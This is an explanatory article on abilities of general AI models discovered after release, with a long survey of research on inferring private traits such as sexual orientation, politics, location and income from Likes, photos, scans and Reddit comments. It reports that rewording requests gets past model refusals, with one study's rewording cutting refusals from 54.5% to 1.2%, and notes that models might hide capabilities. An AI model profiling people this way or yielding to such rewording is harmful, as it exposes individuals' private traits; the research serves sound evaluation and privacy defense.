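# Capabilities of general AI models found after release, and what they mean for the timing and coverage of evaluations

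## What counts as an unanticipated capability

A general AI model is one that its developer trains on broad data, such as text from across the web, and that people use for many tasks the developer did not choose in advance. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Nobody specifies in advance everything such a model will be able to do. The developer tests it on a selection of tasks before releasing it to the public, and users sometimes find abilities that the developer never tested for or announced. This complicates safety testing, because developers decide whether and how to release a model partly based on the tests they run beforehand.

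GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, is an early example. During training, OpenAI staff noticed that it could speak Italian and write Python, neither of which they had expected. After release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded the rival developer Anthropic, told this story on stage in February 2023. He added that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after putting it in front of "a million people". He worried that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that".

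Gerrit De Vynck, Rachel Lerman and Nitasha Tiku reported the remark in the Washington Post that month, in an article about Microsoft's misbehaving chatbot. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) reproduces the passage, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) quotes the line to support an argument discussed below.

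OpenAI had not planned for the model to write Python, but found before release that it could. It did not know at release that the model could also write JavaScript. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, Amodei recalls that his team had done no work to get the Python ability. They had scraped the web, and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of what they scraped was Python. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its later coding model Codex, similarly reports that GPT-3 could write simple programs from docstrings (short descriptions of what a piece of code should do) although nobody had explicitly trained it for code. Writing JavaScript was not a large step from writing Python, since a scrape of the web that includes Python presumably includes JavaScript too, and anyone at OpenAI who had asked the model for a web page might well have got one.

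### Capability, elicitation, evaluation, release

A *capability* is something a model can do under some prompt, with some tool or in some setting, even if it doesn't do it by default. For example, a model that refuses to write malware when asked plainly, but writes it when the user rewords the request, is capable of writing it. A capability is *latent* if the model has it but nobody has yet drawn it out or measured it.

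*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's capabilities with better prompts, worked examples, tools, more computation or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance in a test and its performance with better elicitation.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model, and a *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests for things that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Evaluations are better at showing that a capability exists than at ruling it out. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, illustrates this with a hundred tests of whether a model can lie. If the model lies once, that is strong evidence that it can, but if it never lies, you know for certain only that it did not lie in those hundred tests.

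*Release* is when people outside the developer get access to the model, through a product, a programming interface that other software can call, or a download of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Whether a model has a capability also depends on the level of performance required, which people often leave unstated. OpenAI wrote a set of programming problems called HumanEval to evaluate Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of them, and GPT-3 solved 0%. GPT-3 could program in the sense that excited its makers, but not by the standard of HumanEval, the first serious test they built. Someone who had seen only GPT-3's HumanEval score would have reported that it could not program, and would have had little reason to expect Codex's result.

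### Four situations that share a name

People call a capability "unanticipated" in at least four situations:

1. Smaller models lacked the capability and larger ones had it. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the case of arithmetic, which GPT-3 models gained as they grew larger, although OpenAI had given them no explicit arithmetic training.

2. The model had the capability at release and nobody had tested for it. The JavaScript websites belong here.

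3. People had tried the capability but had elicited it badly. Users of one image-and-text model were already making pictures with it when they found, as Hendrycks and colleagues report, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (the name of a video-game graphics engine) to the request made the pictures markedly better. Asking a language model to reason step by step is the better-known trick of this sort.

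4. Everyone knew about the capability, and then it became cheap or easy enough to matter. The chip company NVIDIA published StyleGAN, a narrow model that generates photorealistic faces, in December 2018. It put the model online for anyone to use in February 2019, and later that year people discovered fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces as their profile pictures.

The arithmetic case is the contested one. Anderljung and colleagues describe the pattern behind it: a model's overall error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seem to arrive suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness is largely a product of how researchers keep score. Take a sum with a ten-digit answer, and give credit only if all ten digits are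 right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Let *p* climb steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, and the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improved gradually; the all-or-nothing score made it look like a jump. (The numbers are only an illustration, but this is the mechanism.)

Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They added that even if some smooth measure would have predicted the jump, nobody knows beforehand which one to pick. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem could count as "less wrong" because the number is close, or because only one step in the working was mistaken.

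These positions are compatible, since a developer with the right measure might see a capability coming, but most developers lack one. Under either position, a larger model needs fresh tests. Early signs of a capability do not settle much either, because people interpret them differently. Amodei recalls that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, could pick up English-to-French translation from five examples, but did it so badly that a word-for-word dictionary would have been about as good. Some people concluded that the model was terrible at translation, while his own group took the result as a reason to build a much bigger one.

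The four situations overlap, especially where further training is involved. When OpenAI trained its GPT models further to make Codex, it probably drew out some latent skill and taught some new skill, and no definition will settle how much of each. For safety purposes, it is more useful to ask what a person could get out of the model after release at a price they could afford. By that standard, a capability counts if someone can get it with a clever prompt or a few hundred dollars of extra training, but not if it takes a new training run at the scale of the original.

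Some late discoveries are defects, not capabilities. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that an odd string of characters made it malfunction. The defect came to light the way unanticipated capabilities do, when someone tried an input that the developer had not.

The four situations are kept apart because different people could have caught each one, at different times. A developer can catch a skill that comes with scale by testing every larger model afresh. Catching an untested skill requires someone to think of it or to watch what users do. A test for a badly elicited skill already exists but has to be run with more effort. When a skill becomes cheaper or easier to use, the model itself may not have changed, so testing the model alone won't detect the difference. Someone has to monitor prices, tools and who has access. For example, specialists have long been able to work out who wrote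 an anonymous text. If a chatbot can do it for anyone who pastes in a paragraph, much of what is new is how easy it has become.

### Where the idea comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues described the problem in 2021, in a list of open research questions for machine learning safety. They noted that an older system trained to classify handwritten digits can do little else, so its limits are obvious, whereas with large models "sometimes capabilities are only discovered after initial release". They suggested that large research groups scan their models for many capabilities that nobody had yet observed, using a growing set of tests. They also raised the possibility of models that hide what they can do, and pointed to simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" whenever the program was monitoring them.

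The phrase *capability overhang* caught on a little later. Anderljung and colleagues trace it to a 2022 issue of Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic. On his blog in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted Clark's comment that GPT-4, like GPT-3 before it, had a capability overhang, and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its capabilities or possible misuses.

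*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) gave the term its usual meaning, which is a capability that a model has but the AI research community does not realise it has. The paper's example is step-by-step prompting, which researchers demonstrated when GPT-3 was already many months old.

An overhang covers capabilities that were not tested for or were poorly elicited. It excludes skills that only larger models have, which Shevlane and colleagues treat separately as "emergence", and changes in the world around the model, such as the arrival of newer models that it can use as tools. The metaphor is slightly misleading because it suggests a measurable quantity. Measuring an overhang would require eliciting the hidden capabilities, which would then no longer be part of it. CFG compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who have not been told how many eggs there are,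 which seems more accurate.

Anderljung and colleagues based an argument about regulation on this observation. They defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and they named three problems with governing it.

The first is the *unexpected capabilities problem*: dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They argued that skills can appear suddenly as models are scaled up, that a general model might be good at more tasks than anyone can test, and that people keep improving a model after its release by training it on new data, connecting it to tools or finding better prompts.

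The next difficulty, called the *deployment safety problem*, is stopping a model from causing harm once the public is using it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Context makes this harder, since the same request for fluent copy can come from a company writing to its staff or from a propagandist.

Their *proliferation problem* is that models spread. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The following month, a Stanford group tried to recreate ChatGPT by adapting LLaMA with sample outputs from an OpenAI model, which cost less than $600.

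Unexpected capabilities make the other two problems, safe deployment and proliferation, worse. A developer that does not know about a capability will not have trained its model to refuse the relevant requests, and will not be looking for them in its usage records. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to have some chance of working against dangers nobody has identified, which is much harder than blocking a list of known ones. A developer may also learn how important it was to contain a model only after someone has published, copied or stolen it. Anderljung and colleagues also conclude that rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or power companies, assume that regulators can tell in advance where the dangerous uses will be, which is impossible for a capability nobody knows about.

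In 2023 there was a fair amount of evidence that developers do not know everything their models can do, though most of it was anecdotal. There was much less evidence that some of the unknown capabilities would be dangerous. That claim was a forecast from harmless examples, which were arithmetic, Farsi, prettier pictures and better reasoning. Anderljung and colleagues said themselves that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. The two 2023 papers also have seven authors in common, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

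There was also disagreement about how to respond to this observation. OpenAI argued in 2023 that learning from real-world use is a critical part of making AI systems safe, since no laboratory can foresee every use and abuse (Anderljung and colleagues quote this statement beside Amodei's remark). On this view, gradual release is a way to find out what a model can do. That is reasonable for a model behind an interface, where the developer can add a safeguard or withdraw access once a user finds a problem. The argument is much weaker for weights that anyone can download, because people who discover a capability can keep using it even if the developer later objects.

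## Predicting private traits before general models

Like downloadable model weights, personal data cannot be taken back after publication if someone finds a new use for it. In the 2010s, researchers showed several times that ordinary records, such as lists of liked web pages, profile photos and medical scans, revealed more about people than those people had chosen to tell. *Private-attribute inference* means working out a trait that a person has not disclosed, such as age, income or sexual orientation, from other data about them. These studies used narrow models, each built to predict one trait, but they are still the closest precedent for the inferences that users later found general models could make from a paragraph of text or a holiday photo.

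*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* describes how marketers and computer forensics specialists have long inferred personal traits from the data people leave behind. One large American retailer used shopping records to predict which of its customers were pregnant, so that it could send them offers. Academic researchers also published measurements of how well such predictions worked, often using data that almost anyone could get.

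### Facebook Likes

The best-known of these measurements comes from Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. Facebook users click "Like" to endorse something, such as a band, a brand or a friend's post. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, spread over 55,814 different things.

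In the first of the method's three steps, the researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each Like, and entered a 1 where the volunteer had clicked and a 0 everywhere else. About ten million of the table's more than three billion cells, or 0.3%, held a 1. With so few 1s, two people with similar tastes may have no Likes in common.

They then compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, which finds groups of Likes that tend to go together and describes each person by how well they match each group. They kept the 100 most important groups, which reduced each person's data from 55,814 numbers to 100. For sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, which they knew for fewer volunteers, they kept only 30.

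Finally, they fitted a regression for each trait. For age, the equation was

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the *C*s are a person's 100 numbers and the *β*s are weights chosen to fit volunteers of known age. For yes-or-no traits they used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability. They fitted each model on nine-tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, then rotated, so the model never made a prediction about someone whose answer had helped to fit it. Both techniques were decades old by then.

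The answers came from several places. The volunteers' profiles gave their politics and religion. The researchers counted a man as gay if his profile gave his interest as men only, and judged ethnic origin by looking at profile pictures. The main results for two-way distinctions were:

| Distinction | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
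| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight (women) | 75% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21, or not | 60% |

For numeric traits, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For "openness", a personality trait that covers curiosity and liking for new experiences, it was 0.43. When people take the same openness test twice, their two scores correlate at 0.50, so the Likes were nearly as informative as a second sitting of the test. The Likes look good in this comparison partly because the test, which had 20 questions for five traits, measured openness rather badly. For the other traits, the Likes did about half as well as a second sitting.

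A meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* supports the earlier personality figures, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five standard personality traits. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to income, predicting it for 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43.

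The predictions relied very little on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues had labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model used weak evidence from popular pages, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, and nobody has a good explanation for that. Users could not have kept a trait private by avoiding the pages that revealed it, because they had no way to know which pages those were.

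The privacy threat people drew from this result is to gay men who have not declared their orientation, but the men counted as gay in the sample had declared it on their profiles. Men who have not declared it may well like different things, and the study could not test how well the model works on them because it had no record of their orientation to check against.

### What "88%" means

The percentages in the table are easy to misread, and so is the abstract's statement that the model correctly tells gay men from straight men "in 88% of cases".

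The figure is an *area under the curve*, or AUC. The model gives each person a score, and the AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen gay man higher than a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. The curve plots the share of gay men the model flags against the share of straight men it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold score for flagging someone. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both shares.

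In practice, nobody supplies such pairs. About 4.3% of the men in the sample were classified as gay, so a rule that calls every man straight would be correct for about 95.7% of them. But its AUC would be 50%, the same as guessing at random, so it would be useless for telling gay men from straight men.

A test with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 50 of 1,000 men are gay, a test with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of the gay men) and 80% specificity (it clears 80% of the straight men) flags 40 gay men and 190 straight men. Only about 17% of the 230 men flagged are gay. These rates correspond to an AUC of about 88% if the scores of both groups form bell curves of the same width and the threshold sits halfway between them.

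Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, made the same point with a more accurate test. If 4% of people are gay and the test correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, 27% of the people it flags are gay. Even a test that identified every gay person would have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly before most of the people it flagged were gay.

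Such a model can still do harm. In the worked example, a flagged man is more than three times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random, which is accurate enough for an advertiser. Someone who wants to flag fewer straight men by mistake can flag only the highest scores, but will miss more gay men. A persecutor may not care about mistakes. Kosinski and colleagues warned that a prediction could endanger someone's life even if it was wrong, and in a country that punishes homosexuality the 190 straight men would be in danger too.

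### Four years of public Likes

Facebook introduced the Like button in February 2009, and the paper appeared online in March 2013. For about four years, people had been liking pages on subjects such as curly fries and Britney Spears, and Facebook had been making those Likes public by default, before anyone published a measurement of how much they revealed.

The public went four years without this measurement, though some people may have known the result sooner. Facebook had all the data and advertisers had some of it, and either could have run the same regression without telling anyone. Researchers had also already shown that a person's position in a network of Facebook friends predicted sexual orientation. Still, an ordinary user in 2010 had no way to find out what a list of Likes revealed, and by 2013 the list was long. This resembles a capability that a general model has at release but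 nobody has tested for, since the data and the mathematics were both available and someone only had to combine them and check.

### Putting names to records

The Likes study predicted the traits of people whose identities were known. An older line of research studied *deanonymization*, which means finding out which person is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record.

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of five-digit zip code, date of birth and sex. There are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date across 80 years of births, and an American zip code has under 10,000 residents on average, so most people's combination is unique within their zip code. Medical data sets often included all three fields with names removed, while voter rolls listed the same fields with names. Sweeney had already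 matched hospital records without names to a voter roll and identified those of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts.

Film ratings, like birth dates, can identify people in data published without names. Netflix had published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could find that subscriber's record, even if some of what they knew was wrong. They used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to identify the Netflix records of known users, which revealed the users' apparent political preferences and other sensitive information.

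So deanonymization and trait inference make each other easier. Attaching a name to a record reveals every trait in it about that person, and each inferred trait narrows the list of possible names. In both cases the people who released the data had removed what they thought was identifying, including names, but had not considered what someone could do with a second data set. Language models have since made the second data set easier to exploit, as a later section describes.

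### The dispute over faces

In 2017 the debate extended to photographs and became much angrier. Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, used 35,326 pictures of white Americans from a dating website. About half showed people looking for a same-sex partner. They cropped each picture to the face and fed it to a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise individuals. The network turned each face into about 4,000 numbers, and a regression on those numbers predicted the person's orientation. The method was the same as in the Likes study, except that a neural network compressed the data.

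With one photo per person, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women. With five, it rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw the same pictures scored 61% and 54%.

Wang and Kosinski also offered an explanation, which caused most of the trouble. They argued that exposure to hormones in the womb gives gay men and lesbians faces that are less typical of their sex. As evidence, they trained another network to tell men from women in photographs and used its output as a measure of femininity. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* recounts that gay men's faces came out as more feminine on this measure, and lesbians' as more masculine. But such a network can use makeup and stubble as well as bone structure. Two gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the study "junk science".

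In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell accepted the accuracy figures but disputed the explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they wore glasses, eyeshadow or a beard, then used only the answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian. They were right 63% of the time when they picked the woman who didn't wear eyeshadow and flipped a coin if both or neither did. Adding six questions about makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, compared with the network's 71%. Picking the taller woman was right 51% of the time.

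They also suspected the camera angle. If straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, their chins will look larger and their foreheads smaller, which is the difference Wang and Kosinski had attributed to hormones. An earlier experiment supported this suspicion. People could identify gay men from Facebook photos with about 58% accuracy, but with only 52% when friends had posted the photos.

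The survey is strong evidence that presentation could explain the result for women. The evidence is weaker for men, because the network performed better on them and the essay gives no comparable figure. Gelman and colleagues added that the people in the sample were on a dating site and wanted others to know whom they were looking for. Photos chosen for that purpose contain deliberate signals, so a model that detects those signals has not necessarily found anything people were hiding.

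#### Replications

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work for a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, with 20,910 dating photos from many countries. He got an AUC of 68% for men and 77% for women from one photo, and 78% and 88% from three. The basic finding therefore survived a new data set, although this time women were easier to classify than men. (Leuner suggests that some transgender women among the straight women in his sample may be part of the reason.)

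Leuner then blurred the photos to five by five pixels, which left no jaw, nose or eyes to measure. A model trained on them still reached 63% for men and 72% for women, so much of the signal was evidently in things like lighting, skin tone and background. Another result also weakened the face-shape theory. The outline of the face was at least as informative as any other part of it in Wang and Kosinski's data, but among the least informative in Leuner's.

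But the explanations critics favoured did not fully account for the results either. When Leuner balanced his sample so that gay and straight men were equally likely to have facial hair, the AUC fell only from 68% to 67%, and balancing for glasses gave the same result. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation. He also ran his models on pairs of photos in which the critics had made themselves look stereotypically gay in one and stereotypically straight in the other. No model's prediction changed within a pair, but six photos of three people are too few for a proper test.

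Kosinski and Wang count both Leuner's thesis and *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022, by a different Wang) as successful replications. The predictions did replicate, but the 2022 paper's title implies that the signal comes from how people present themselves, which is what the critics had been arguing.

#### Politics, and photographs taken in a laboratory

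Political views make a useful comparison because hardly anyone expects liberals and conservatives to be born with different faces. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used Facebook and dating website photos of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. An open-source face recognition network turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a regression used these to predict political orientation. For the American dating site users, the AUC was 72%. People manage about 55% on the same task, and a 100-item personality questionnaire reached 66%.

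Some of this accuracy came from demographics, since older people, men and white people in America are more often conservative. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points. Predictions from head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair together were 59% accurate, so the network was using more than those features. He conceded that better measurements of such temporary features might explain the whole effect. He also left out about half of the dating site's users, who had described themselves as centrist, undecided or something else, which made the task easier.

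*Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* raised a more basic doubt: nobody had yet mapped which parts of the photos the algorithms relied on, or confirmed that they used the face at all.

For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023), researchers photographed 591 people in a laboratory, controlling for expression, head position and self-presentation. After they removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, a facial recognition algorithm's predictions correlated with political views at 0.22. A model fitted to these photos also predicted the political views of 3,401 politicians from ordinary pictures, with a correlation of about 0.13.

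A correlation of 0.22 is small. If the scores follow bell curves, the algorithm would pick the more conservative of two random participants about 57% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 72%, which benefited from demographics and from leaving out people in the political middle. Human raters did almost as well with the same laboratory photos, at 0.21. So, at least for politics, a faint signal remains when grooming and pose are removed, but the algorithm had no real advantage over people in this setting.

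Kosinski's account has moved closer to his critics'. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), he said that "we're not really talking about faces here", but about images of faces, which also reflect self-presentation, image quality and head orientation.

For someone whose photo is already online, the cause matters less than the dispute suggests, because the trait can be predicted from the photo either way. The cause matters more for how long a model keeps working, since one that relies on glasses and beards will become less accurate as fashions change. Kosinski answers that if liberals started wearing cowboy hats, the algorithm would be wrong a few times and then adjust. That is plausible as long as someone keeps supplying it with new photos of people whose politics are known.

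### Medical scans

Patients don't choose how they look in a retinal photo, so medical images avoid most of the argument about selfies. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network at Google on photos of the back of the eye from about 284,000 patients, most of them taken to screen for eye disease caused by diabetes. The network predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 97% and their age to within about three and a quarter years on average. It distinguished smokers from non-smokers less reliably, with an AUC of 71%.

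The result for sex was the surprising one, because eye specialists had looked at such photos for decades without learning to tell whether the patient was a man or a woman. They had little reason to try, since the patient's sex was already on file.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and got AUCs between 91% and 99% on chest X-rays. Radiologists cannot do this. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, such as differences in body mass, bone density and disease, but none came close to accounting for the result. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 55%. The networks could still predict race after the researchers had filtered the images until a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

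The researchers worried more about diagnosis than privacy, because hospitals usually know a patient's race already. A network trained to find pneumonia could also learn to detect race and do worse for some groups, and a radiologist checking its work would see nothing wrong with the image.

Experts cannot always tell in advance what a model will be able to predict from data. A thoughtful person might have guessed that Likes and selfies contained information about private traits, and human judges could find some of it. But even the best experts would have been wrong about retinal images and X-rays, so the only way to find out was to train a model and measure its accuracy.

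### A predictor built on purpose

In each of these cases, people had collected data for one purpose, but it also contained information about something else. Likes were for sharing tastes, the Netflix ratings for improving recommendations, and the scans for finding disease. A privacy review based only on each data set's purpose would have passed all of them. The Likes, many of the profile photos and the Netflix ratings were already public before anyone published a measurement of what they revealed, though hospitals and clinics kept tighter control of their scans.

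The models themselves are a less close precedent. None of the trait predictors surprised its makers the way GPT-3's JavaScript surprised OpenAI. Researchers suspected that a trait might be predictable, gathered data on thousands of people whose trait was known, and trained a model to predict it. The accuracy may have been unexpected, but a model built to predict sexual orientation does not turn out after release to predict income as well. These studies are therefore evidence that data contains hidden information, but they don't show that a model trained for other purposes will learn to use that information, let alone report it to anyone who asks.

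The face studies come nearest to showing a latent capability. They used networks trained to recognise individuals, and Kosinski deliberately chose an off-the-shelf one so that he would be studying an existing threat rather than creating a new one. The 2,048 numbers it produced for each face contained information about political views, even though these had played no part in its training. Extracting that information required a regression and the stated politics of a great many people. Few stalkers, employers or police forces had such a data set, so this requirement was a real, though accidental, protection. A general model that could make the same kind of guess from a plain request would remove that protection.

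## How general models infer personal traits from text and images

General models can guess personal traits, although nobody trains them to. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word in a text. Clues about the writer make this easier, because a retired teacher in Glasgow and a teenager in Dallas tend to finish the same sentence differently. A model that picks up on signs of age and region makes fewer mistakes, and training reinforces whatever reduces mistakes.

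The training text also links traits to writing, because people on the web often mention their age, job or home town in the same post as their habits and opinions. The Facebook Likes study needed volunteers whose traits were known, whereas a model trained on much of the web gets an enormous number of such examples without anyone labelling them. Developers later train the model to answer questions, so users can then ask it to guess a writer's traits.

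### Three clues in one comment

Suppose an anonymous commenter complains that a "nebby" neighbour criticises their driving and that newcomers never let the first car turn left when the light goes green, then mentions that gas was 36 cents a gallon when they got their licence.

The gas price suggests the writer's age. Gas cost about that much in the United States in the early 1970s, and Americans often get a licence at 16, so the writer was probably born in the mid-1950s and is now about 70. "Nebby" means nosy in western Pennsylvania. People also say it in parts of Scotland and northern England, but the price is in cents, which makes Pennsylvania more likely. Drivers in Pittsburgh let an oncoming car turn left first so often that the habit is called the "Pittsburgh left".

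The clues are much stronger together than apart. About 0.7% of Americans live in or around Pittsburgh, so the odds that a random American writer lives there are about 1 to 140. Suppose Pittsburghers are 50 times as likely as other Americans to mention the turning habit and 40 times as likely to write "nebby" (both numbers are invented). Either clue alone would raise the probability to about one in four. If the clues are independent, together they raise the odds to (50 × 40) to 140, or about 14 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

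A language model may reach its guess differently, but it needs similar background statistics. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 had them by giving it a few traits from American census records of foreign-born New Yorkers and asking it to guess another, such as income or place of birth. With no examples to learn from, GPT-4 did almost as well on place of birth, income and sex as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), language models given people's answers to a standard personality test predicted their answers on other psychological scales nearly as accurately as algorithms trained on the study's data set.

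### Inference and memorization

When Staab and colleagues wrote, most research on language models and privacy was about *memorization*, where a model repeats passages from its training data, which may include someone's phone number. Memorization endangers only people whose data was in the training set. Inference also works on text the model has never seen, including text written after its training ended. Deleting the Pittsburgh commenter's posts from the training data would therefore not protect the commenter, because the guess depends on facts about Pittsburgh and gas prices.

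A test on old web posts could mistake recall for inference, so Staab and colleagues gave models the opening of 720 comments from their data set and asked for the exact continuation. The close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a handful of other widely copied items, which makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for their results. However, they could not run the check on Anthropic's models, and a model might retain a fact about someone without being able to recite the comment it came from.

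### The first broad measurement

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all posted in forums likely to contain personal details. Two of the researchers spent a week reading the comments and guessing eight of the users' traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

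The researchers rated how certain they were of each guess and how hard it was to make. In one example, a commenter remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, which makes the person's age fairly easy to work out. If the commenter had said "in first grade" instead, it would be one level harder. The researchers used web search for the hardest cases. They kept the 1,066 guesses they were at least "quite certain" about and treated them as the right answers.

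GPT-4 was the most accurate of nine models. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did 95.2% of the time. GPT-4 had less information than the researchers, who could see which forum each comment came from. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

Labelling the profiles took people 112 hours, worth about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or four cents a profile. Private detectives could already profile individual commenters this way, but the lower cost makes it feasible to profile a whole forum.

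#### Anonymizers and refusals

Removing identifying details from text only partly prevents a model from inferring personal traits. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that blanked out places, dates, ages, numbers, organisations and names. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The tool helped most where the writer had stated the trait outright, cutting accuracy on the easiest cases from 85% to 44%. On the hardest cases, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the tool doesn't recognise slang or local customs as personal information.

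Researchers have since changed how they test anonymizers. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) has a language model profile each text's author from the original and anonymized versions, then compares the two profiles. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who uses an off-the-shelf model and changes only the prompt.

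Refusals offered even less protection in 2023. Google's models declined 10.7% of the profiling requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a filter unrelated to profiling. These rates are weak evidence of what refusal training can achieve, because developers had aimed it mainly at offensive and dangerous content and had hardly tried to prevent profiling.

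Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards details that reveal where users live, their age and their sex. It guessed correctly 59% of the time. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so the experiment shows that someone could build such a chatbot, but gives little evidence of how real people would respond to it.

### Photos that do not show their owner

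*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to photos, using *vision-language models*, which accept images as well as text. The face studies of the 2010s had looked for traits in the person pictured, but this study mostly used Reddit photos with nobody in them. In one example, a model infers that the occupant of a dormitory room probably lives in Wisconsin from a logo on the wall of the Green Bay Packers, a Wisconsin football team.

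The researchers labelled the photos themselves, which gave them 554 labels, and tested seven models. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was right 77.6% of the time, and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. The best open model reached 66.4%. GPT-4V's results for the seven traits that both studies covered resemble GPT-4's results on text:

| Trait | GPT-4 on Reddit comments | GPT-4V on Reddit photos |
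|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Location | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The photo figure for location includes answers that named only the right country. Only about 58% of GPT-4V's answers were as precise as the label, which often gave a city or state. This rose to about 65% when the model could enlarge parts of the photo it chose.

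When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V plainly, it refused 54.5% of the time and got 20.6% of the answers right. A simple rewording of the request cut refusals to 1.2% and raised accuracy to 76%, which is an elicitation gap of about 55 percentage points.

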